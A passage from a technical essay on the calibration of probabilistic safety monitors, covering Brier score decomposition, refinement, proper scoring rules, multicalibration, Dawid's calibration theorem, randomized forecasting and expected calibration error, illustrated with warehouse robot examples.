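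Monitor B has a much worse Brier score than monitor A, but miscalibration accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, and B's resolution is slightly higher. Nearly all of the gap comes from the base rate, because more episodes fail on a wet floor and the outcomes are therefore harder to predict. When two monitors are scored at different sites, the one with the lower Brier score is not necessarily better.

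The size of the calibration term can also mislead. Monitor B's reports of 0.99 contribute only 0.6 × 0.02² = 0.00024 to it, and its reports of 0.90 contribute the rest. But when a failure carries a loss of 50, the error at 0.99 causes the harm.

### Refinement

Resolution is a single number, but two calibrated monitors can distinguish cases in different ways. DeGroot and Fienberg use a stricter comparison, called refinement. In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) explains that one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if passing the first's forecasts through a noisy channel, which randomly alters them, could produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as the second's.

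Formally, let ν₁(x) be the share of cases in which the more refined forecaster reports x, and ν₂(y) the share in which the other reports y. There must be a rule h(y | x), the probability of turning a report of x into y, such that for every y

Σ h(y | x) ν₁(x) = ν₂(y) and
Σ h(y | x) x ν₁(x) = y ν₂(y), summing over x.

The first condition gives each scrambled report the required frequency, and the second keeps the scrambled reports calibrated. For example, Monitor A is more refined than the coarse monitor because anyone can replace its reports of 0.90 and 0.50 with 0.80. Those two reports make up 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 of the cases, and 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.32 = 0.80 × 0.4. Of all calibrated forecasters, the constant forecaster is the least refined and a forecaster with perfect foresight is the most refined.

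If one forecaster is at least as refined as another, DeGroot explains, anyone who can consult only one should choose the first, whatever the decision and whatever the possible outcomes are worth. This guarantee is so strong that many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked by refinement. Suppose monitor D watches the same 1,000 episodes as monitor A. It reports 1.00 for 570 of them, none of which fail, and 0.80 for the other 430, of which 86 fail. Both monitors are calibrated. If a failure costs 50, the operator pays 430 with monitor D and 700 with monitor A. If a failure costs 5, he pays 280 with monitor A and 430 with monitor D, whether he halts the doubtful episodes or runs them. The better choice depends on the cost of a failure because monitor D is better at finding episodes that are certain to end safely, while monitor A is better at finding the most dangerous ones.

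The Brier score does rank them. Monitor A scores better, at 0.0579 against 0.0688 for monitor D, but would cost the first operator 270 more. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that scores of this kind always agree with refinement when refinement can rank the monitors. When it can't, the ranking depends on how the score weights different decisions, and an operator who knows his own costs has no reason to accept it.

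### Why calibration comes first

A calibrated predictor can be useless, and it can score worse than a badly calibrated one. *Calibeating* also considers a forecaster who gives a 75 percent chance of rain on the wet days and 25 percent on the dry ones. He is badly calibrated, because it always rains after a 75 percent forecast and never after a 25 percent one. But his forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, and his Brier score is 0.0625, which is better than the 0.25 of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50 percent.

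If a forecaster says 75 percent before every event that happens and 25 percent before every event that doesn't, anyone with a record of his forecasts can correct them by reading 75 percent as 100 and 25 percent as 0. No such correction can help a forecaster who always says 50 percent. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. A correction relabels groups of cases that the predictor has already formed. It can merge two groups, but it can't split one because it adds no information about how the cases within a group differ.

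The usual aim is therefore to get as much resolution as possible while keeping the predictor calibrated. Improving resolution requires better sensors, more data or a better model. Calibration is easier to achieve, but without it users cannot take the reported probabilities at face value. If a developer advertises only that a monitor is calibrated, users still don't know how much resolution it has.

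### Proper scoring rules and hedging

A scoring rule is proper if an honest report has the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Accuracy and Calibration*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), applies the strict condition to the probability itself, so that someone who assigns 70 percent should expect every other number to be less accurate.

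The Brier score is strictly proper, for the same reason that a user who trusted the report did best by repeating it in the earlier task of naming a number. The absolute error |x − Y| is not proper. If a forecaster believes that an episode has a 0.7 chance of ending safely and reports x, his expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x, which is lowest when he reports 1. A developer who chose a safety predictor by its absolute error would therefore reward overconfidence. The logarithmic score, which is −log x if the event occurs and −log(1 − x) if it does not, is also strictly proper. DeGroot and Fienberg show that every proper score splits, as the Brier score does, into a part for calibration and a part for refinement.

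Seidenfeld objected that scoring forecasters on the calibration part alone is improper in the short run, because it gives them a reason to hedge. A forecaster can expect to score better by ignoring some of what he knows and reporting the more predictable frequency of a larger class.

Suppose a forecaster assesses two episodes with independent outcomes. He believes the one on a dry floor has a 0.9 chance of ending safely and the one on a wet floor has a 0.5 chance. His employer groups the episodes by the probability he reports and averages the squared gap between that probability and the observed frequency of safe endings.

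If he is honest, each report applies to one episode, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1. The expected squared gaps are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and he can expect a calibration score of 0.17. If he reports 0.7 for both, they form a single group with three possible results:

| Safe endings | Probability | Observed frequency | Squared gap from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.09 |
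| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.49 |

His expected score is now 0.085, half of what honest reports would give him, so he looks better calibrated even though he has told his employer less. Pooling makes his Brier score worse, raising its expected value from 0.17 to 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the resolution he lost by pooling.

With 1,000 episodes of each kind, the expected calibration score is 0.00017 for a predictor that separates wet floors from dry ones and 0.000085 for one that pools them. The incentive to pool is then negligible, which is why the objection concerns the short run. But pooling never makes the expected score worse, however long the record, so the score gives no reason to distinguish wet floors from dry ones.

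DeGroot and Fienberg doubt that human forecasters try to maximize their expected scores. A forecaster may care more about his reputation or the people who rely on him. This doubt doesn't apply to a program fitted to minimize a score, because the fitting procedure optimizes nothing else. Fitting a program to minimize calibration error alone could produce one that predicts the base rate for every case.

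### Averages that hide groups

The pooled report of 0.7 is calibrated over the two kinds of floor together but wrong for each. The same thing can happen without any intent to hedge. Suppose a monitor reports a 0.90 probability of a safe ending for each of 100 daytime and 100 night-time episodes. If 99 of the daytime episodes and 81 of the night-time ones end safely, the total is 180 of 200, or 90 percent, so the monitor is calibrated overall. But it understates the safety of the daytime episodes by nine percentage points and overstates that of the night-time ones by the same amount.

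The errors cancel in any total as long as the mix of day and night episodes stays the same, but they stop cancelling when someone chooses the cases. Suppose an insurer charges for ten failures per hundred episodes reported at 0.90, and the warehouse owner, who knows that failures are more common at night, insures only the night shift. For every hundred of these episodes, the insurer collects premiums for 10 failures and pays for 19. He would have lost nothing by insuring every episode, so he could not have foreseen the loss from the monitor's overall record.

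Dawid describes a forecaster with a similar weakness, who treats rain like the toss of a biased coin. After r wet days out of n, he puts the chance of rain tomorrow at (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the share of wet days settles at some value, his forecasts settle at the same value and he is calibrated, even if rain is far more likely after a wet day than after a dry one. Dawid suggests exposing this weakness by checking his forecasts only on days that follow a wet one. The same kind of check exposes the forecaster who hedged on the two floors, because nine in ten dry-floor episodes end safely but his reports for them average 0.7.

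A second monitor can also identify the group in which the first one fails. In an example from DeGroot, recast here as 16 episodes, two monitors each report either 0.25 or 0.75.

| First monitor | Second monitor | Episodes | Safe endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Each monitor is calibrated on its own, but that isn't enough to determine how to combine their reports. The first monitor reports a 0.75 probability of safety in 12 episodes, of which 9 end safely, and 0.25 in 4 episodes, of which 1 ends safely. The second has the same record. An episode ends safely exactly when the two monitors agree. An operator who averaged their reports would assign 0.50 to the episodes where they disagree, all of which end unsafely. The operator would also be most worried about the episode in the last row, where both report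 0.25, even though it is certain to end safely.

### Multicalibration

An obvious remedy is to require calibration by day and by night as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extend this requirement to many groups, which may overlap. They were concerned about discrimination, such as a lender giving every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The estimates would be calibrated for that community, but its most creditworthy members would be refused along with the rest of the community.

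Multicalibration assumes that each case i has a true probability pᵢ*. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if we can set aside at most a fraction α of the group so that, for every v, the average pᵢ* among the remaining members with report v is within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection. The monitor that reports 0.90 for everything is not α-multicalibrated on {day, night} for any α below 0.09.

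Their algorithm repairs one group at a time:

1. Start with an estimate of 1/2 for every case, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals.
2. For each group and each interval, collect the members of the group whose current estimates fall in that interval. Skip any set that is too small to matter.
3. Compare the average estimate in the set with the frequency in the data. If the gap is too large, shift every estimate in the set by that amount, without going below 0 or above 1.
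4. Repeat until no set needs a shift, then replace the estimates in each interval with their average.

On the 200 episodes, the first pass moves the daytime estimates from 0.50 to 0.99 and the night-time ones to 0.81, and then nothing is left to correct. When groups overlap, the process can take many passes, because correcting the estimates for the night shift may introduce errors in the estimates for heavy loads. It must still end, because each correction reduces the total squared distance between the estimates and the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, and that distance cannot fall below zero.

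The sets to be checked depend on earlier shifts in the predictions, so repeated checks against the same cases can fit noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore run the checks with a procedure that limits how much any single case can influence the result, and they prove that the calibration carries over to new cases.

Unlike plain calibration, multicalibration tends to improve resolution. Splitting the 0.90 prediction into 0.99 and 0.81 lowers the Brier score on these episodes from 0.09 to 0.0819. In general, requiring multicalibration provably reduces accuracy very little, if at all. For any set of existing predictors, there is a multicalibrated one whose squared error exceeds that of the best of them by less than 6α.

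The guarantee covers only groups that someone specified in advance and whose membership can be computed from the data about each case. If nobody records whether the floor is wet, no rule can pick out the wet-floor episodes. The groups also have to be reasonably large. The number of cases the proof requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises about 32-fold when the smallest group shrinks from a tenth of all cases to a hundredth. Computing time is also a limit, because the general algorithm checks every group in turn, and under standard cryptographic assumptions any method's running time must grow as some power of the number of groups. These limits matter for safety because the dangerous group is often small and nobody has thought of it.

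Demanding calibration on every possible group would not solve the problem, because some groups can be identified only after the outcomes are known. After a month of operation, someone could gather all the episodes that ended in a crash and complain that the monitor had given them an average safety probability of 0.95. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a mayor who complains that her city's sunny days were as sunny as anyone else's but were forecast to have a higher chance of rain. Dawid excludes such groups from his calibration checks. The decision to include a day may depend on anything known the day before, but not on whether it rained.

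### What does 0.99 mean for a single case?

Calibration is a property of many episodes, but an operator wants to know whether the current one will end safely. Suppose the monitor reports 0.90 for a robot that is about to enter aisle 7 at night. Of the 200 episodes with this report, 90 percent ended safely. Of the 100 of these that took place at night, 81 percent did, and of the 20 at night in aisle 7, 95 percent did. If a failure is 8 times as bad as a halt, the operator should let the robot proceed only when the probability of a safe ending is above 0.875. He should therefore let it proceed if he uses the first or third figure, and halt it if he uses the second. He could keep narrowing the class until it contained only the current episode, but the frequency of safe endings in that class will be 0 or 1 and is not yet known. Philosophers call the question of which class to use the reference-class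 problem.

One response is that the right answer is the case's own true probability, which we try to estimate from frequencies in various classes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues appear to take this view when they assign each individual a pᵢ*. But they also describe pᵢ* as the probability given all the information available to the algorithm, so it would change if the algorithm had different sensors.

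Dawid does not assume that any such number exists. In his view, a forecast is rarely an estimate of an objective probability behind the event, and is better understood as an estimate of the outcome Y itself, which will be 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.99 is then a guess at Y that is very close to 1, and we need only the outcomes to judge a series of such guesses. This avoids the problem when we are assessing a forecaster, but it does not help the operator at aisle 7, who still has to make one decision from three different frequencies.

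Direct inference is the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members. Seidenfeld contrasts Henry Kyburg's and Isaac Levi's accounts of it. Roughly, Kyburg holds that the operator should use the narrowest class for which he has adequate statistics. Suppose long records put the frequency of safe endings at 0.81 for night episodes, but he knows only that the frequency for aisle 7 at night is between 0.60 and 1. That range is too vague to conflict with 0.81, so he should use 0.81. Levi objects that ignorance about the aisle is no reason to disregard it. For Levi, the operator may rely on 0.81 only if he knows that the aisle makes no difference to the chance of a safe ending. Otherwise, 0.81 does not settle his probability, and he may have to leave it indeterminate.

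Both positions have drawbacks. Levi's condition is hard to meet because every episode has features whose relevance nobody has investigated. An operator who applied it strictly might never get a definite number from any monitor. Under Kyburg's rule, features that someone has counted always take precedence over those that nobody has. Suppose the monitor reports 0.99 and the operator notices a puddle that the camera has missed. If he has no figures for puddles, the rule leaves his estimate at 0.99.

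DeGroot defines a forecaster as a well-calibrated expert *for you* if you would adopt his probability as your own. You would do so if you believed that he had all of your relevant information and handled it as you would. On most nights the operator can believe this of the monitor, because he has no information about the floor that the monitor lacks. Once he has seen the puddle, he no longer can, and he has to form his own estimate of the risk, with 0.99 as one piece of evidence.

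## Can a forecaster be sure of being calibrated?

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns how his past forecasts turned out must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. A forecaster is coherent if his probabilities obey the laws of probability theory, so that nobody can combine bets he considers fair into one that is sure to lose him money. Bad forecasters can be coherent too, so a forecaster's certainty that he is calibrated doesn't help an operator decide whether to adopt his probabilities.

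### Dawid's theorem

The forecaster takes cases one at a time. Before case i, he knows how every earlier case ended, and he may know much more. His estimate p̂ᵢ is his probability, given all of this, that case i will end safely (Yᵢ = 1). All his estimates come from a single probability distribution Π, which covers everything he might observe.

A critic then picks cases for a test set. He can use anything the forecaster knows, including the estimate itself, but he must decide whether to include a case before he sees how it ends. If the test set grows without limit, then

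(share of test cases that end safely) − (average estimate for those cases) → 0

with probability one according to Π.

To check calibration at 0.90, the critic picks the cases with estimates within 0.01 of 0.90. The average of these estimates is also within 0.01 of 0.90, so the forecaster is certain that the share of cases that end safely will end up within about 0.01 of 0.90. The critic could just as well pick night-time cases, or cases that follow a failure.

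For the proof, let dₘ be the error Y − p̂ in the m-th test case, and consider the sum

U = d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3 + … + dₘ/m.

Before each test case, the forecaster's expected value for the error is zero, because p̂ is his own expectation of Y. This makes U a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Since Y is 0 or 1, the variance of dₘ is at most 1/4, and that of dₘ/m is at most 1/(4m²). The variances of a martingale's steps add up, so the variance of U never exceeds

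(1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41.

A martingale with bounded variance converges with probability one. But U could not converge if the average error stayed near 0.1, for example, because U would grow like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which increases without limit. In general, whenever U converges, the average error goes to zero (Kronecker's lemma), which proves the theorem.

Every expectation and variance in the proof comes from Π, so the conclusion is about what the forecaster believes. The proof requires no assumption about how the cases really turn out.

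### A forecaster who cannot doubt himself

Suppose that monitor B's estimates came from a coherent distribution that took the monitor's past record into account. That distribution gave each of the 600 episodes with a report of 0.99 a 0.01 chance of failing, whatever had happened before. The chance of 18 or more failures was therefore about 1 in 20,000, yet 18 episodes failed. If the monitor reports 0.99 for the next episode, that estimate already takes those 18 failures into account.

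A coherent forecaster can still learn. If he began by wondering whether the floor was wet, he would have lowered his estimates as the failures came in. But Π already includes that learning. Dawid writes, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent." For example, the forecaster cannot coherently arrive at 0.99 from everything he knows, including his record, and then change it to 0.97 because of the same record.

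Dawid found this disturbing because he accepted a form of Cromwell's rule, which tells people not to give probability zero to anything that might really happen. He made an exception for idealized events, such as a dart landing on one exactly specified point. The exception doesn't cover miscalibration, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster has to give his own miscalibration probability zero. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as he would the output of a statistical program, and modify or replace them when their record is bad. He admitted that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it will work better.

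Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, accepted the theorem but did not share the worry. He thought it reasonable to believe that in the infinitely far future he would learn everything that can be learned about whether it will rain tomorrow. He also pointed out that nobody has a distribution like Π, because it would have to specify in advance how the forecaster would respond to every future discovery in meteorology. Since no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite one, he asked how much bad calibration should make a forecaster change his mind. Dawid answered that this is a matter of judgement, much like choosing when to reject a hypothesis in a statistical test.

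Kadane's second point defends human forecasters well, but not a program that applies Bayes' rule to a fixed prior (its probability distribution before it sees any data), because the program does have such a distribution. Other people still don't have to share the program's certainty. Dawid thought the paradox was harmless for statistical systems because their users never believed them infallible. An operator can read monitor B's 0.99 as 0.97 and remain coherent, as long as 0.97 is his own probability.

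### Forecasts without feedback

The theorem requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before he makes the next forecast. Seidenfeld showed what can happen otherwise, using a coin known to have either two heads or two tails. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely must give a probability of heads for each of the next 100 tosses before seeing any of them. His forecasts of 0.5 are coherent, but he knows they will be miscalibrated by 0.5, because the coin will land heads either every time or never.

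If the forecaster sees the result of each toss before forecasting the next, the problem disappears. He says 0.5 for the first toss, learns which coin it is, and gives the correct forecast of 0 or 1 for each of the other 99.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, give the general conditions. A coherent forecaster who knows all the previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, and for a set of events that he considers exchangeable (meaning that their order makes no difference to his probabilities), he expects it if and only if he also considers them independent. The variance of the observed frequency helps to explain why. If each of n events has probability p and any two have covariance c, that variance is

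p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

The first term shrinks to zero as n grows, but the second approaches c. For independent events, c is zero, so the frequency settles at p. For the two-sided coin, c is 0.25, and the frequency stays 0.5 away from the forecast no matter how many times the coin is tossed.

The same thing can happen when a company installs new software on a whole fleet at once. Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that a new braking program works, and that if it doesn't, all 600 robots will fail to stop. The probability he gives each robot of stopping safely is 0.99, and his expected number of failures is 6, but the actual number will be 0 or 600. If all 600 fail, his record will look terrible even though he made only one mistake. Whether the robots all fail or all stop safely, they should count as a single test of his judgement.

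### No prior is calibrated on every sequence

Dawid saw that a coherent forecaster could escape his paradox by being calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, which would justify the forecaster's certainty. He doubted that such a forecaster could exist but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can.

The proof uses an adversary who controls the weather and knows each forecast before choosing that day's weather. If the forecast probability of rain is x, he makes it rain with probability

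f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is greater than 1/2.

No forecast x equals f(x), the frequency of rain when the forecast is x. It rains 70 percent of the time when the forecast is 0.2 and 10 percent of the time when it is 0.9. So if the forecaster uses any value over and over, the observed frequency of rain will not match it.

An even simpler adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace this argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Both versions work whether or not the forecaster is coherent, so they defeat every method that determines the forecast from past information. A safety monitor could have a similar problem without anyone intending it. If workers walk in front of a robot only when the monitor shows a high probability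 of safety, the display may cause the accidents that make the monitor's estimates wrong.

How worrying this is depends on how common such sequences are. Schervish showed that for every forecasting method there are uncountably many sequences on which it is miscalibrated. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because a coherent forecaster gives them probability zero. Belot (2013) answered with a result from topology in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*. Suppose two players take turns extending a sequence of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as she likes. One wants the forecaster to be calibrated and the other wants him to fail. The player who wants him to fail can always win. On each turn, she keeps adding days that contradict the forecast until the average error is at least 0.25, either on the days with a forecast of 0.5 or more or on the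 days with a lower one. Since she does this infinitely often, the two average errors cannot both converge to zero. Topologists call a set of sequences typical if a player can always force the result into it in this way, so the sequences on which the forecaster fails are typical.

This doesn't mean we should expect forecasters to fail. By the same standard, the share of heads never settles down in a typical sequence of coin tosses, because a spoiler could always add a long enough run of heads or tails, but nobody expects that from a real coin. Belot's argument is more effective against the claim that rationality requires certainty of success. A coherent forecaster is certain that he will be calibrated, even though he can describe in detail the sequences on which he would fail.

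### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

These adversaries all need to know the forecast before they choose the outcome. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) let the forecaster choose each forecast at random. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts and outcomes, but not the forecast drawn today. The forecaster can then bring his probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as he likes, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

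*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that a forecaster can be nearly calibrated against any adversary by randomizing. The proof treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster wants a low calibration error and the adversary wants a high one. The only forecasts allowed are 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. If the adversary has to announce his strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices, the forecaster can work out the true probability of each outcome, round it to the nearest allowed value, and be calibrated to within about 1/k. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has a randomized strategy that works about as well against every adversary without an announcement.

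That proof shows that a strategy exists but not what to report. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a procedure simple enough to run by hand. For each allowed value x, keep track of the gap

G(x) = (number of safe endings after a report of x) − x × (number of reports of x).

If some value has a gap of zero, the forecaster reports it. Otherwise, the forecaster finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a positive gap and the upper with a negative gap, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps. Such a pair always exists, because the gap at 0 can't be negative and the gap at 1 can't be positive.

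Suppose the allowed values are tenths and none has a gap of zero. The procedure has reported 0.6 for 50 episodes, and 34 of them ended safely, 4 more than the 30 implied by the reports. It has reported 0.7 for 40 episodes, and 26 of them ended safely, 2 fewer than the 28 implied. The procedure now reports 0.6 with probability 1/3 and 0.7 with probability 2/3.

To see why this works, consider how the next outcome changes the sum of the squared gaps. If the report is c, the gap there becomes G(c) + Y − c, so the sum changes by 2G(c)(Y − c) + (Y − c)². The last term is at most 1 and doesn't matter in the long run. The average value of G(c)(Y − c) is

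1/3 × 4 × 0.4 + 2/3 × (−2) × 0.3 ≈ 0.13 if the episode ends safely, and
1/3 × 4 × (−0.6) + 2/3 × (−2) × (−0.7) ≈ 0.13 if it does not.

The two are equal, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. They are also small, since both equal 1/3 × 4 × 0.1, where 0.1 is the distance between neighbouring values, and a finer grid makes them smaller. A slight variant of the procedure guarantees a long-run calibration error of no more than half that distance, or 0.05 for a grid of tenths. The guarantee only takes effect over time. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that for randomized forecasters in general, the error beyond a chosen tolerance can shrink no faster than 1/√T over T forecasts.

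The procedure uses no information about the robot, so a monitor could run it with the camera off. Foster and Hart say that "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, because the method only repairs the past record. If monitor A's episodes came in random order, the reports of a monitor with no camera would have to settle near the base rate of 0.914, so it would be no more useful than the constant forecaster.

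The method also fails if anyone can act on the report before the outcome is settled, as the workers in front of the robot do. Foster and Hart offer a weaker standard for this case, continuous calibration, which pools nearby reports instead of treating 0.699 and 0.70 as unrelated. A forecaster can meet it without randomizing, even if everyone sees the forecast first. Suppose the adversary makes it rain only when the forecast is below 0.5. The forecaster ends up making forecasts just below and just above 0.5. It rains after all of the lower ones and none of the higher ones, but it rains after about half of them overall, which matches the pooled forecast.

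### Can a stricter test expose ignorance?

Demanding more than calibration doesn't solve the problem. Vovk and Shafer prove that a randomized forecaster can pass any given battery of statistical tests if he knows the tests and keeps each forecast hidden until the outcome is settled. They treat a test as a betting strategy for a sceptic, who bets at the forecaster's odds without ever going into debt. The forecasts fail if the sceptic becomes infinitely rich. Changing the scoring rule doesn't make the requirement stricter either. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a forecaster who is calibrated by the usual quadratic measure is also calibrated by every bounded proper scoring rule.

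Alvaro Sandroni proved a similar result for tests that end after a fixed number of cases. If such a test nearly always passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the cases can nearly always pass it too. Foster and Vohra explain this with a test that has only one case. Almost any forecast might be the true probability, so a test that must pass any forecaster who reports the true probability has to pass almost everyone.

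They also describe some ways around the result. One is to use a test that is computationally hard to pass without knowledge. Vohra and Lance Fortnow designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if he can factor large numbers. Another is to compare forecasters. If one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a test devised by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein can identify him within a fixed number of cases. But if neither knows anything, both may pass a comparative test.

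*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) proves that if two sequences of forecasts both pass a very rich set of calibration tests, they must eventually agree. Suppose that one forecaster's probability exceeded the other's by at least 0.1 infinitely often. A critic could pick out those cases before seeing their outcomes. Both average forecasts would then have to match the observed frequency in those cases, which is impossible because the averages differ by at least 0.1.

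The theorem is consistent with the earlier examples of calibrated forecasters who disagree forever. For instance, the forecaster who always gives a 50 percent chance of rain when it rains every other day passes only the plain test, and fails when the test is limited to days that follow a dry one. Dawid regarded the agreed values as objective probabilities for that sequence of outcomes, relative to a body of information. A forecaster with a camera and one without it can still disagree, because the critic can use the images to choose test cases only for the first. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any forecaster passes the critic's tests, and on Belot's typical sequences no computable method does.

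### Is long-run calibration idle?

Seidenfeld argued that when forecasters get feedback, long-run calibration is no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster is already sure that he will achieve it. Two such forecasters can disagree about every episode and still both expect to be calibrated in the long run.

He is correct about what forecasters can promise in advance. Dawid's agreement theorem is consistent with this, because each of two forecasters who disagree will expect the other to fail. But the theorem also shows that they can't both be right if they keep disagreeing and the tests are rich enough, so the outcomes can be evidence for one over the other even though their own expectations can't. However, the theorem concerns an infinite record, and any finite record is compatible with both opinions.

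In *The calibration question*, Lad (1984) went further and called limiting frequencies irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event. He defined calibration operationally as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and showed that every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated under this definition. A forecaster can reasonably blame a bad run on luck, but he has to weigh that against the possibility that he didn't know enough.

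The last point is sensible, but the definition removes what made calibration useful to anyone other than the forecaster. If monitor B's estimates were coherent, they would count as well calibrated by Lad's standard even if three times as many failures occurred as they implied. An operator wants to know whether events given a probability of 0.99 happen about 99% of the time on his floor, and he can't learn that from a standard that every coherent forecaster meets.

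### What assurance and a passed test are worth

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose an operator thinks there is an even chance that a new monitor's estimates will be calibrated on new cases. If the monitor gives a probability of 1 that they will be, the operator's probability stays at 0.5, because a coherent monitor would give that probability whether or not its estimates were calibrated.

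A passed test can be much stronger evidence. If 95 percent of good monitors would pass and only 10 percent of bad ones, a pass raises the operator's probability that the monitor is good from 0.5 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90. But if the bad monitors adjust their reports to balance their past errors, they might also pass 95 percent of the time, and then a pass leaves the probability at 0.5. A good monitor could even look worse calibrated than a bad one, as can a forecaster who always gives a fair coin its true probability. *Truthfulness of calibration measures* proves a similar result for other independent events, as long as their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

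The operator can make passing a calibration test more informative by freezing the monitor beforehand, so that it can't use the test outcomes to adjust its later forecasts to offset earlier errors. A frozen monitor that always reports the base rate would still pass, so the operator should also check calibration on subsets that the developer didn't know about in advance, such as episodes sorted by another monitor's reports.

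Failing a long test is more informative than passing one. A forecaster who gets feedback can become calibrated without knowing anything about the cases, so ignorance doesn't excuse him if he remains badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who had to make all his forecasts in advance has a better excuse, because a single wrong assumption, like the engineer's about the brakes, could explain his whole record.

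## How is calibration measured, and what if failures are rare?

An operator checking a monitor's calibration has only a finite record of reported probabilities and outcomes. The operator has to summarize how far the reported probabilities are from the observed frequencies and judge how much of the gap is due to chance. Both tasks are harder when failures are rare.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

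A reliability diagram sorts cases into bins of similar estimates and plots one point per bin, with the average estimate on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of safe endings on the vertical axis. A calibrated predictor's points lie near the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence about safety. Monitor B has points at (0.99, 0.97), (0.90, 0.80) and (0.50, 0.50). The gap at 0.90 is easy to see, but the gap at 0.99 is hardly wider than a plotted dot, even though three times as many episodes fail there as the estimate implies. The points also don't show how many cases each bin contains, so a good diagram includes the counts.

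The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin k contains n_k of the n cases, with average estimate p̄_k and a share ȳ_k of safe endings, then

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) |p̄_k − ȳ_k|, summed over the bins.

For monitor B, this is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.042.

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which for monitor B is 0.10. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests it for risk-averse uses, because an average can hide a large error. But the largest gap isn't always the most harmful one. When a failure is 50 times as bad as a halt, the harm from monitor B comes from its reports of 0.99, where the gap is only 0.02. The maximum also depends on how the bins are chosen. With ten bins of equal width, the reports of 0.90 and 0.99 fall into the same bin, and the maximum drops from 0.10 to 0.047, while the ECE stays at 0.042.

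### A check on published tables

The square of the ECE can never exceed the Brier score on the same data, however wide the bins are. The gap in a bin is the absolute value of the average of p̂ − Y, which is at most the average of |p̂ − Y|. Weighting the bins by size and adding them up gives

ECE ≤ average of |p̂ − Y| ≤ √(average of (p̂ − Y)²) = √(Brier score).

The second inequality holds because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.

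The Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE when both are computed on the same predictions. If a table lists an ECE of 0.20 beside a Brier score of 0.03, something is wrong, because 0.20² is 0.04. The two numbers may come from different sets of cases, or from before and after recalibration. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the numbers are right, because the Brier score also includes uncertainty unrelated to calibration. For monitor B, the squared ECE is 0.0018, far below the Brier score of 0.0937.

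### What bins hide and what they add

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that wide bins can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a monitor estimates a 0.92 probability of ending safely for each of 500 episodes, of which 490 do, and a 0.98 probability for each of another 500, of which 460 do. In a bin from 0.9 to 1, the average estimate is 0.95 and 950 of the 1,000 episodes end safely, so the measured error is zero. But both estimates are off by 0.06, and the monitor gives the higher one to the more dangerous episodes.

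Narrow bins have the opposite fault. Take a perfectly calibrated monitor that reports slightly different values, all close to 0.90, for 1,000 independent episodes. Its true ECE is zero, but chance alone produces these average measurements:

| Number of bins | Episodes per bin | Average measured ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.180 |

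In the last row, each bin holds one episode with a frequency of 0 or 1, so the measurement says nothing about calibration.

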